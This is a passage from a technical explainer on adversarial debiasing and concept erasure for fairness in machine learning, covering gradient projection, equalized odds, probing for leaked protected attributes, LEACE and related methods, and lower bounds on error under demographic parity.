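| Task gradient only | (−4, −3) | −25 | −8 |
| Gradient reversal without projection | (−2, −3) | −17 | −4 |
| Task gradient minus projection | (0, −3) | −9 | 0 |
| Full rule | (+2, −3) | −1 | +4 |

Plain gradient reversal improves the task quickly but still lowers the adversary's loss. In this example, reversal alone would raise that loss only if α exceeded 2. The full rule raises the adversary's loss immediately, but loses almost all the progress on the task. With α at 2, the full rule would raise the task loss.

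The projection also removes the part of the task gradient shared with the adversary's gradient even when that part would have increased the adversary's loss, so only the last term of the update is left to increase it.

### What the adversary must receive

An adversary can penalise only the information it receives, so its inputs determine which criterion the method enforces:

| Criterion | Adversary's input | Adversary's training examples |
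|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Prediction | All |
| Equalized odds | Prediction and true label | All |
| Equal opportunity | Prediction | Only those with the favourable true label |

For demographic parity, the adversary should be unable to learn anything about a person's group from the prediction, and for equalized odds, nothing beyond what the true label already reveals. The lender satisfies equalized odds but not parity, so an adversary that receives only its decisions can still predict group to some extent. If it guesses Group 1 for approved applicants and Group 2 for rejected ones, it will be right about 118 of the 200 applicants, or 59%.

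An adversary that receives only the true labels does better. It can guess Group 1 for the 70 applicants who would repay, 50 of them correctly, and Group 2 for the 130 who would default, 80 of them correctly, for an accuracy of 65%. Adding the lender's decisions does not improve this figure, because approved and rejected applicants with the same true label have the same mix of groups. The ratio of Group 1 to Group 2 is five to two among those who would repay and five to eight among those who would default. Since the decisions give the adversary no further information about group, it puts no pressure on the lender's model to change.

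Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of equalized odds contains a misprint. It says that the prediction and the protected attribute must be independent given the prediction, a condition that every model meets. The condition should be on the true label Y, as the equation on the following line correctly shows:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Z = z, Y = y)

Here Ŷ is the prediction and Z is the protected attribute. During training, Ŷ has to be the model's numerical score, because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient.

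These definitions treat the recorded label as the "true label", which is a problem when the records are biased. In the earlier example of biased assessors, selection by merit satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds when measured against the records. An adversary trained only on people recorded as qualified would therefore not penalize this rule, while an equalized-odds adversary would push the model away from it, even though it is correct.

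### A toy example with a negative weight

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data. Each person has a protected variable r, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a hidden quantity equal to r plus random noise. The predictor receives r and a noisy measurement u of the hidden quantity, and predicts whether a second noisy measurement is above zero.

An ordinary logistic regression learns roughly the first formula below. With an adversary for demographic parity, it learns roughly the second:

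ordinary: σ(0.7u + 0.7r)

debiased: σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The weight on the protected variable, r, has gone from positive to negative. The negative weight cancels the information about r that u carries, although it may look like discrimination in the opposite direction. On average, u is 0 in one group and 1 in the other. The debiased model depends only on u − r, which averages 0 in both groups and has the same spread in both.

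| Person | Ordinary model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0, u = 0 (average for the group) | 50% | 65% |
| r = 1, u = 1 (average for the group) | 80% | 65% |
| r = 0, u = 1 | 67% | 77% |

The average member of each group now gets the same prediction. Deleting r from the inputs would not have achieved this, because the model would still have used u. A logistic regression given u alone would have to ignore it to reach parity, which would make the model useless. Given r as well, the model can compare each person with their group's average.

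In the second and third rows, two people with the same measurement, u = 1, get predictions of 65% and 77% solely because they belong to different groups. A developer who is not allowed to use the protected attribute in decisions cannot use this solution. Parity also discards accurate information here, because the labels in the simulation are correct and about 50% of the people with r = 0 have a positive label, compared with 76% of those with r = 1.

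The method also works when the protected variable is a number on a scale. Zhang and colleagues used it to debias analogy completion with word embeddings, using a direction in the embeddings that separates male from female words. For "he is to she as doctor is to ...", the original model's top four answers were "nurse", "nanny", "fiancée" and "maid". After debiasing, they were "nurse", "obstetrician", "pediatrician" and "dentist". "Nurse" stayed first because it was the closest word to "doctor" in those embeddings.

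### What the proof guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a predictor trained this way satisfies the chosen criterion. They first show that, by the end of training, seeing the prediction does not lower the adversary's loss. The adversary can always ignore the prediction, so once training has settled, its loss cannot be higher than it would be if it did so. The predictor can always give everyone the same output, which would leave the adversary with at least that loss, so the adversary's final loss cannot be lower either.

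The second part connects this loss to fairness. If two thirds of the people in a dataset are men, an adversary that ignores the predictions does best by giving everyone a 67% probability of being a man, for an average logistic loss of about 0.64. If the predictions contained any information about sex, the best possible adversary could use it to get below 0.64. If it cannot, the predictions are independent of sex, so demographic parity holds. The proof for equalized odds is the same, except that the adversary also receives the true label.

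The proof assumes that:

- both models converge, meaning that their weights settle at final values;
- the adversary is powerful enough, and has enough data, to reach the lowest possible loss;
- the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights, so that it has no false low points in which training could get stuck;
- the same loss is concave in the predictor's weights, so that it has no false high points.

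Neural networks generally violate the last two assumptions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, adding that proofs about machine learning often need such assumptions. But in their conclusion they call the assumptions "reasonable" and say that the method can enforce its constraints however complex the predictor is. For neural networks, the proof is a reason to try the method but does not guarantee the result.

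Gradient training can fail to converge even when the loss is convex for the player minimising it and concave for the player maximising it. Suppose one player chooses a number w to minimise the product w × u, and the other chooses u to maximise it. The product is linear in each number, so it meets both conditions, and the saddle point is w = u = 0. But if both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they spiral away from that point, and their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per step. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it.

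The guarantee also depends on what the adversary can compute. If it can compute only linear functions, for example, fooling it ensures at most that the prediction has no linear relationship with the protected attribute. *BiMi Sheets* describes the debiased predictions as free of any group information "that the adversary can exploit", so they may still contain information that a stronger adversary could use.

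### The Adult census result

Zhang and colleagues' main test used Adult, a standard dataset drawn from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is sex. In the test data, 30% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than that. The researchers trained one logistic regression without an adversary and another with an adversary meant to enforce equalized odds.

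Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, or by 249 correct predictions out of 16,281. The confusion matrices give the following results:

| Result on test data | Women, ordinary | Women, debiased | Men, ordinary | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives (low earners predicted to be high earners) | 120 of 4,831 (2.5%) | 313 of 4,831 (6.5%) | 697 of 7,604 (9.2%) | 533 of 7,604 (7.0%) |
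| False negatives (high earners predicted to be low earners) | 265 of 590 (44.9%) | 263 of 590 (44.6%) | 1,194 of 3,256 (36.7%) | 1,416 of 3,256 (43.5%) |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

The debiased model comes close to equalized odds. The gap between women's and men's false positive rates fell from 6.7 to 0.5 percentage points, and the gap between their false negative rates fell from 8.2 to 1.1 points. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant, but the test data included only 590 high-earning women, so the test could have missed a gap of up to about four points in false negative rates.

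About 95% of the reduction in the false negative gap came from the model getting worse for men. It missed 222 more high-earning men than before and recognised only two more high-earning women. If a bank had used the model to offer better terms to high earners, high-earning women would have gained almost nothing from the debiasing. Philosophers and lawyers call narrowing a gap this way levelling down, and it is a common objection to fairness criteria that only compare groups.

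The false positive rates moved closer together, with 164 fewer errors for men and 193 more for women. Whether the extra errors harm women depends on how someone uses the prediction. Being mistaken for a high earner might help a woman who wants a credit card but hurt one who needs a fee waiver. The extra errors also make a positive prediction less reliable for women. Of the people the ordinary model predicted to be high earners, 73% of the women and 75% of the men really were. For the debiased model, the figures were 51% and 78%.

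Accuracy also fell more for women than for men, by 3.5 points compared with 0.5. Equalized odds does not prevent this difference, because it compares error rates separately for high and low earners, and most women in the data were low earners.

### Keeping training stable

In early attempts at the published Adult result, training kept getting stuck, and the models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues got better results by gradually increasing the adversary's influence. They set α to √t, where t is the number of training steps so far, and made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t. Between step 100 and step 10,000, α rises from 10 to 100 while the step size falls by a factor of 100. The adversary's influence grows relative to the task's, but its absolute effect on each step shrinks by a factor of ten, which keeps the weights from diverging.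 Even so, Zhang and colleagues call the training "often touchy", because poor settings quickly make it diverge.

Earlier researchers had similar trouble. Edwards and Storkey explain that the predictor gets only weak gradients from an adversary that is too good and uninformative ones from an adversary that is too poor. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above about 90%, for example, and pausing the predictor's when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%. Ganin and Lempitsky raised α smoothly from 0 to 1 because their adversary's signal was mostly noise at the start. It reached 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.99 halfway through.

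Beutel and colleagues found that results on the Adult dataset varied much less between runs when the adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women. Balancing the examples also led to a larger improvement in fairness and a larger loss of accuracy. Madras and colleagues changed the adversary's loss, averaging it within each group before combining the groups so that the larger group could not dominate. Their results were still uneven, which they attributed to the instability of adversarial training.

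Later comparisons suggest that the problem persists. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), adversarial debiasing on Adult reached 81.6% accuracy with an equalized-odds gap of 14.2 ± 8.6 points, while a penalty added directly to the loss reached 83.0% with a gap of 2.4 ± 1.2 points. The paper proposes that penalty, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own. But the large spread for adversarial debiasing fits what Zhang and colleagues reported, and Zhang and colleagues' own result comes from a single pair of trained models. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which compared debiasing methods across many datasets, reported more favourable results for adversarial debiasing. It tended to rank well, although its rank varied considerably and it often lost a lot of accuracy in exchange for fairness.

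Some researchers now combine an adversary with a simpler penalty. In *FairITR*, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) did this for models that choose among several treatments, such as drugs for stroke patients or marketing emails for customers. They attached the adversary to the last hidden layer, reasoning that because it has more dimensions than the output, the network has more room to remove sensitive information while keeping what it needs for the decision. They also penalized covariance between the output and the protected attribute, in case adversarial training failed to converge.

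Chen and colleagues tested their method on data from an email campaign, where the protected attribute was whether a customer had bought women's merchandise in the previous year. They measured unfairness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two groups are treated identically. Their method scored 0.05, compared with 0.50 for a standard method with no fairness term, and the estimated share of customers who visited the website was almost the same, at 18.3% and 18.4% respectively. Because their method uses both an adversary and a penalty, this comparison does not show how much the adversary contributed. Their proof of fairness also requires the adversarial game to reach its global optimum, but the adversary in their experiments was only a linear classifier.

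### The need for protected-attribute labels

An adversary can learn to predict race or sex only if some of the training examples are labeled with it, but a small number can be enough. In most of their tests on the Adult dataset, Beutel and colleagues found that labels for 500 people, about 1.5% of the training data, improved fairness noticeably. They trained the adversary on those examples alone and the predictor on the full dataset.

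Developers can discard the adversary after training, so the finished model needs a person's protected attribute only if it is one of the model's inputs. This is an advantage over methods that correct predictions afterwards with a different rule for each group. But a model without that input cannot compare people with their group's average, as in the toy example.

Even a small set of labels can be hard to obtain. Du, Yang and colleagues note in *Fairness in Deep Learning* (2019) that the law often forbids developers to collect data on race and ethnicity. As an exception, the European Union's amended AI Act allows developers and users of AI systems to process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not suffice and they meet safeguards on security, access and deletion (text in the Future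 of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

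## Whether the protected information is really removed

An adversary that predicts a person's race or sex no better than chance may be too weak to detect information that is still there, so researchers check the finished representation by training a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the same attribute.

### A fresh probe after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran this check in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, using networks trained on Twitter messages. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained happy or sad emojis, which the researchers had deleted, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the tweet author's race, gender and age. The researchers balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time on every task and attribute. The race labels came from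 an earlier model that inferred race from location and wording, so in practice they separate African-American English from standard American English.

During training the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. The researchers then trained a probe with the same architecture on the same data. For race in the sentiment network, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time and the probe 56.0%.

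| Task and attribute | Probe, no adversary in training | Probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training reduced the probe's above-chance accuracy by more than half for race in the sentiment network, but by only about a sixth for gender. On 166,000 new tweets from the same source, the race probe was slightly more accurate, at 59.7%.

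A network could in principle remove protected information from its representations of the tweets it trained on, but not from those of new tweets. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training and testing probes on the training tweets alone. The probes still predicted the protected attribute correctly 58% to 64% of the time, so the network had not fully removed the information even from the training tweets.

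It is odd that a probe outperforms an adversary of identical design. One possible reason is that the network keeps changing while the adversary trains. Suppose a network stores a person's group as +1 or −1 in a single number and flips the sign each time the adversary learns it. The adversary will be right about half the time, but a probe trained on the frozen network will learn the current sign and always be right. Elazar and Goldberg found evidence for a different cause, rare words. Tweets for which the probes consistently identified the author's race contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes were split. The network may have seen such words too rarely to learn to neutralise them.

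### Whether the leak carries over to other texts

A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned what the probes had found in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). A probe uses any correlation in its sample, including accidental ones that will not bias decisions about other people. They therefore took probes trained on the original gender and age data and tested them on other texts.

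| Test sample | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors from the original dataset | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| 100 other Twitter authors | 50.9% | 52.6% | not tested | not tested |
| A separate set of tweets | 51.6% | 50.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
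| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

Outside the original dataset, nearly all results are within two points of guessing. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leak was specific to one sample.

The probes' poor performance on new texts does not show that adversarial training removed the information, because they did just as badly there for networks trained without an adversary. Within the original dataset, the probes also stayed above chance on authors absent from their training data. Barrett and colleagues only tested existing probes on the new texts. They did not train new probes there, which might have found the same information in a different pattern, and they did not retest race, where the largest leaks had been.

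They accept Elazar and Goldberg's main point, that adversarial training does not always remove the attribute. An adversary's accuracy during training is therefore poor evidence of removal. But a probe that beats chance on one sample is also poor evidence that a model will treat groups differently elsewhere. A developer who worries about deployment should test on data from where the model will be used.

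### More and stronger adversaries

To reduce the leak, Elazar and Goldberg strengthened the adversary in three ways: they made it wider, gave its loss more weight, and used several adversaries at once with different random starting weights. Each method helped in some settings, but none removed the leak completely. Five adversaries lowered the race probe's accuracy in the sentiment network from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn its task.

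The gains were less reliable when the training data was built to correlate race with sentiment, with 80% of one sentiment class coming from one racial group and 80% of the other class from the other group. A probe then identified race correctly 73.5% of the time without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Its accuracy was higher with wider adversaries, at 64% to 69%, and fell to 58.6% with five adversaries.

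Adversaries that differ only in their starting weights tend to learn the same thing. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) added a penalty that grows when two adversaries' hidden layers overlap, to encourage each adversary to detect a different trace of race. They trained on tweets with a similar 80% skew and tested on balanced ones.

| Training | Sentiment accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Race read from last hidden layer | Race read from output |
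|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three adversaries with overlap penalty | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Accuracy rose because race helped predict sentiment in the skewed training data but not in the balanced test data. With the penalty, results also varied less across ten runs.

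The fourth column is harder to dismiss, because a simple linear probe could predict race from the last hidden layer almost as well as before, even though the adversaries targeted that layer. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the underlying pretrained network, which they kept fixed. The decisions still became much fairer, so adversarial training changed how the network used race far more than how strongly it encoded race.

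### Erasing an attribute from a finished representation

Askari and Golnari used concept erasure on chest X-ray models. This method applies a fixed rule to the finished representation instead of training two networks against each other.

An early method, iterative nullspace projection, dates from 2020. The developer trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and notes the direction w, of length 1, along which it separates the groups. The edit removes everything that lies along that direction:

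x′ = x − (w·x) w

Other directions may still carry the attribute, so the developer trains another classifier on the result, removes its direction too, and repeats.

Each round deletes a dimension, which can also remove useful information. Suppose a representation holds two numbers. The first is t + 1 for women and t − 1 for men, where t is a test score with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The second is t itself. Subtracting the second number from the first separates the groups perfectly, so the first round removes that difference. Both numbers then become their average, t + ½ for women and t − ½ for men. The groups still differ, so a second round removes the one remaining direction, which also removes the test score.

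In Han and colleagues' experiment, nullspace projection cut a linear probe's accuracy on race from 85.6% to 66.6%, far more than any adversary did. But it lowered sentiment accuracy by three points, and the gap in true positive rates fell only from 31.8 to 25.1 points.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, reaches the goal in one step. Nora Belrose and colleagues published it in 2023. Its formula is:

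x′ = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. The matrix W rescales the representation so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the directions that vary with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, the formula reduces to:

x′ = x − δ × [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

where δ is the difference between the two groups' average representations and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. The result gives both groups the same average, and it does so with the smallest possible change to the data, measured by average squared distance.

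In the example with equal numbers of men and women, δ is (2, 0), and the formula subtracts the difference between the two numbers from the first number. Everyone ends up with (t, t), so the test score is unchanged. Setting the first number to zero would also equalise the averages, but it would change the representation twice as much. LEACE needs group labels to calculate the rule, but not to apply it to a new person.

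### What linear guardedness guarantees

A representation is linearly guarded when no linear predictor can use it to predict the protected attribute with a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. This holds exactly when every group has the same average representation, a condition that *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) cites from the work on LEACE.

The proof in one direction is short. A linear predictor's score is a weighted sum of the representation's components, so groups with the same average representation also have the same average score. Logistic and squared loss are convex, so the average loss over a spread of scores is at least the loss at the average score. Giving everyone that average score therefore does at least as well in every group. In the other direction, if the groups' average representations differ, a least-squares line fitted to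 the difference does better than any constant score.

Equal averages leave a great deal to find. Suppose each group is evenly divided between two points:

| Group | First point | Second point | Average | Product of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| B | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

No linear predictor can get its average logistic loss below 0.69, the loss from guessing, but a probe that multiplies the two numbers identifies every person correctly.

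Linear guardedness also does not ensure demographic parity, even when every later model is linear, because the guarantee covers the loss, not the decisions. For example, a lender that approves everyone whose two numbers add up to more than 1 is using a linear rule, but it approves half of group A and nobody in group B.

Saillenfest and Lemberger used three standard collections to measure how much protected information non-linear probes recover after LEACE. GloVe represents single words, which researchers had sorted by how male or female their usage was. *Bias in Bios* contains online biographies labelled with gender and profession, and DIAL provides the tweets with inferred race.

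| Dataset and attribute | Chance | Probe before erasure | Probe after LEACE | Task accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, gender | 50.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% | no task |
| *Bias in Bios*, gender | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% | profession: 80.0%, 79.8% |
| DIAL, race | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% | sentiment: 75.8%, 75.7% |

LEACE barely reduced accuracy on the tasks, but a small neural network could still predict gender and race almost as well as before. The same limit applies to the two chest X-ray studies that erased patients' attributes linearly.

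### The price of non-linear erasure

To defeat every probe, an eraser must make the groups' whole distributions match, not only their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger do this by keeping only a limited number of dimensions, chosen to make the distributions overlap as closely as possible. Their best version first applies a form of LEACE. Keeping fewer dimensions erases more. In *Bias in Bios*, keeping 250 of 768 dimensions lowered a probe's accuracy on gender to 59.7% and accuracy on profession from 80.0% to 70.1%. With 50 dimensions, accuracy on both fell to 54.1%, which is close to chance for gender.

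Removing race from the DIAL tweets reduced task accuracy less than removing gender from the biographies. Two earlier non-linear methods lowered the probe's accuracy to 53.7% and sentiment accuracy by only two points. The researchers had balanced race and sentiment in the tweets, whereas many professions in the biographies are mostly male or mostly female.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured this trade-off more systematically. Their method, Obliviator, uses a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC. Roughly, it adds up how strongly smooth functions of the representation vary with functions of the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. Obliviator trains a series of small networks, each of which lowers the representation's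 dependence on the attribute while preserving its dependence on the original representation and, if labels are available, on the task. Between networks, a further step makes the useful information that does not vary with the attribute more prominent.

They varied the link between race and sentiment in the DIAL tweets, erased race without using the sentiment labels, and recorded sentiment accuracy throughout.

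| Largest racial group's share of each sentiment class | Before erasure | Race probe down to 65% | Race probe down to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Near-complete erasure reduced performance by less than one point when race and sentiment were unrelated, and by almost 15 points at the strongest skew. Much of the loss came near the end of the erasure process. Akbari and colleagues say the loss grows with skew because skewed samples give a biased estimate of the true dependence. But if the attribute and the task really are linked, some loss is unavoidable with any method.

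With the biographies, Obliviator preserved more accuracy in predicting profession when it started from newer language models' representations than from BERT's. Akbari and colleagues infer that part of the lost accuracy is due to how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and not only to how the two are linked in the world.

Akbari and colleagues also show that whether an erasure looks complete can depend on the probe. When they used a single network instead of the full series, neural-network probes could only guess the attribute, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. After the researchers compressed the representation, the neural-network probes did about as well, so the information had still been there in a form that was hard to learn from. They therefore report the highest accuracy from ten probes, three neural networks and seven support vector machines.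 By that measure, probing still scored 8 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier method, depending on the dataset and on whether they had first trained the language model on the task.

Testing with ten probes is better than testing with one, but a different probe might still recover the protected information. Akbari and colleagues say that a theoretical guarantee of optimal non-linear erasure is still an open problem.

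### An autoencoder that receives the attribute

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reported a cheaper way to erase. They train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the input and a decoder rebuilds it. The encoder turns the original representation x into an erased one, z. The decoder must reconstruct x from z and the attribute c, which it receives separately. Training minimises:

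reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, c)

The decoder already has the person's gender, so z can drop it without making the reconstruction worse. Everything else that helps to rebuild x must come through z. The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes dependence on the attribute. The method does not use task labels.

On BERT's representations of the biographies, the autoencoder reduced a probe's accuracy on gender to about 56%, close to chance, while accuracy on profession stayed at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The autoencoder also did better on three other language models. With DeepSeek, for example, it kept profession accuracy at 76% with gender at about 57%, while Obliviator kept profession accuracy at roughly 50% to 70%. These comparisons come from the autoencoder's designers. Figures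 from different papers are hard to compare because weaker probes make any eraser look more thorough.

Simai and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If z is independent of c, the information that z carries about x is:

I(x; z) = H(x | c) − H(x | z, c)

H stands for uncertainty. The first term on the right is how uncertain x remains once c is known, which no eraser can change. The second is how uncertain x remains once both c and z are known, and it is zero if the decoder reconstructs x perfectly. In that case, z contains as much information about x as any representation independent of c could.

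The theorem assumes independence and proves that nothing else is lost, but it does not prove that training has removed the attribute. It also assumes that x is built from the attribute and a second factor independent of it, and that each combination of the two gives a different x. Gender and profession are correlated in the biographies, so the second factor cannot contain everything about a person's profession. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealised and tested it on simulated data. As they strengthened the link between the attribute and one part of the second factor, their probe stayed at chance, and only the linked part became gradually harder to recover.

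### Certifying a representation

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, aim for a statistical guarantee that covers every model others might build on a representation. A user chooses a failure rate, δ, and the largest acceptable demographic parity gap, ε, which is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. With probability at least 1 − δ, no classifier built on the representation will have a gap above ε.

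The procedure first sets part of the data aside. It trains a candidate representation on the rest, then trains an adversary to predict the protected attribute from that representation. The candidate stays fixed while the adversary trains, so the adversary does not have to adapt to a changing representation. The procedure then runs the adversary on the held-out data and calculates a confidence interval for the gap between the groups. If the whole interval lies within ε of zero, the candidate passes. Otherwise, the procedure returns "No Solution Found".

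Suppose the adversary assigns 54% of the first group and 48% of the second to the first group, a gap of six points. With 5,000 people from each group in the set-aside data, a 95% interval runs from about 4 to 8 points, so the representation passes if ε is 10 points. With 200 people per group, the interval widens to about −4 to 16 points, and the same representation fails.

Researchers often estimated earlier limits on unfairness from the training data, so they could set them too low. Testing on fresh data fixes this. In experiments on three datasets, six other methods either exceeded the chosen limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately.

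The guarantee assumes that the people in the data are drawn independently from the same population the representation will later describe, so it does not cover a hospital or lender with different patients or applicants. Like the limit that Madras and colleagues proved, it also assumes the best possible adversary, whereas the procedure trains an approximate one. With a linear adversary, the representation with two points for each group could pass, even though a probe that multiplies the representation's two numbers identifies everyone's group. Known mathematical limits need no trained adversary, but Luo and colleagues found them too loose to be practical.

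A run that ends in "No Solution Found" also counts as a success in the failure rate. If δ is 5% and the procedure returns a representation in only one run out of ten, half of the representations it returns could break the limit without violating the guarantee. A user needs to know how often the procedure finds a solution as well as the guarantee's confidence level.

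## What removing group information costs when groups differ

Erasing race or sex from a representation is hard. Even if it succeeds and no probe can tell the groups apart, a model built on that representation cannot be fully accurate for both groups when their base rates differ.

### A lower limit on error

A classifier that uses only a representation with no group information selects the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that under parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

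The proof is short. For one group, let p be the base rate, s the share of people the model selects and e its error rate. A model that made no errors would select exactly the share p. Each person it wrongly selects pushes s up, and each person it wrongly rejects pushes s down, so s can differ from p by at most e. Under parity, s is the same in both groups, and therefore:

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − s| + |s − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

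The last step holds because going from p₁ to p₂ by way of s cannot be shorter than going directly.

In the earlier lending example, 50% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2 would repay. The two error rates must then add up to at least 30 percentage points, so the lender must be wrong about at least 15% of one group. How the errors fall depends on how many people it approves:

| Share approved in both groups | Lowest possible error, Group 1 | Lowest possible error, Group 2 | Sum |
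|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| 35% | 15% | 15% | 30 points |
| 50% | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| 60% | 10% | 40% | 50 points |

If a lender that could identify every good borrower had to approve 35% of each group, it would still turn down 15 good borrowers in Group 1 and lend to 15 people in Group 2 who would default. Its true positive rates would be 70% in Group 1 and 100% in Group 2, so it would also be far from equalized odds.

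The bound is zero when base rates are equal, and it weakens when parity is only approximate. Zhao and Gordon show that under approximate parity, the sum of the error rates is at least the difference in base rates minus the parity gap. The lender in the original example has a parity gap of 18 points, so its bound is 12 points. With a gap of 5 points, the bound would be 25 points.

The bound is also of little use for a model that is already inaccurate. The original lender is wrong about 20% of each group, a total of 40 points, which is more than the 30 that parity would require. And because the bound counts both groups equally, overall accuracy can stay high even when the error in one group is large. If Group 2 made up 5% of applicants, a lender could be wrong about 30% of Group 2 and no one in Group 1, and still be wrong about only 1.5% of applicants overall.

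### The cost on the Adult data

Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial debiasing on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute. They attached the adversary to the last hidden layer of a small network and varied the weight on its loss.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of men's and women's error rates | Parity gap | Gap between error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points | 11.5 points |
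| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points | 10.6 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points | 11.2 points |

Most of the improvement in parity came with little added error. Raising the weight to 5 removed over 80% of the parity gap and added 0.9 points to the overall error. Raising it tenfold again added another 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4.

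Men's and women's base rates differ by about 20 points, and the network's errors already added up to more than that before any debiasing, so the theorem doesn't explain these particular losses. The bound is only a minimum, and a real model's errors can rise well above it because training may discard useful information along with the group information.

Zhao and Gordon also proved that matching the groups' representations limits the gap between their error rates, provided that the labels contain little noise and nearly the same decision rule is best for both groups. The Adult dataset does not seem to meet these conditions, since the gap barely changed.

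### Two kinds of invariance

A representation has marginal invariance when its distribution is the same in every group. It has class-conditional invariance when, among people with the same label, its distribution is the same in every group. In the lending example, class-conditional invariance requires good borrowers to have the same distribution in Group 1 as in Group 2, and the same for defaulters, but it allows the groups' overall distributions to differ.

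If a representation has either property, so do the predictions of any classifier that uses it and receives no other information about group. Marginal invariance therefore implies demographic parity, and class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds. The reverse doesn't hold, because a classifier can satisfy either criterion at its chosen cut-off while its representation still reveals the group.

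The original lender's decisions show how the two come apart. It approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, so its decisions are class-conditionally invariant. The approval rates still differ, because the groups contain different mixtures of good borrowers and defaulters:

Group 1: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

Group 2: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%

Under class-conditional invariance, a representation can reveal group membership only as far as the true label does. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) point out in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that this condition permits a perfect predictor, so the lower limit on error disappears.

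To train for it, Zhao and colleagues use one adversary for people with a positive label and another for people with a negative label. They also make errors on the two labels count equally in the predictor's loss, however rare one label is. The reason is a formula for any model that satisfies equalized odds:

gap between the groups' error rates = difference in base rates × |false positive rate − false negative rate|

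The original lender's false positive and false negative rates are both 20%, so it is equally accurate for both groups. If those rates were 10% and 40%, it would be wrong about 25% of Group 1 and 16% of Group 2. Keeping the two rates equal closes this gap. On the Adult data, where only a quarter of people have a positive label, the method nearly eliminated the gap between men's and women's error rates but lost a good deal of accuracy. On the COMPAS data, where almost half of the defendants reoffended, it lost less accuracy than the other adversarial methods in the comparison.

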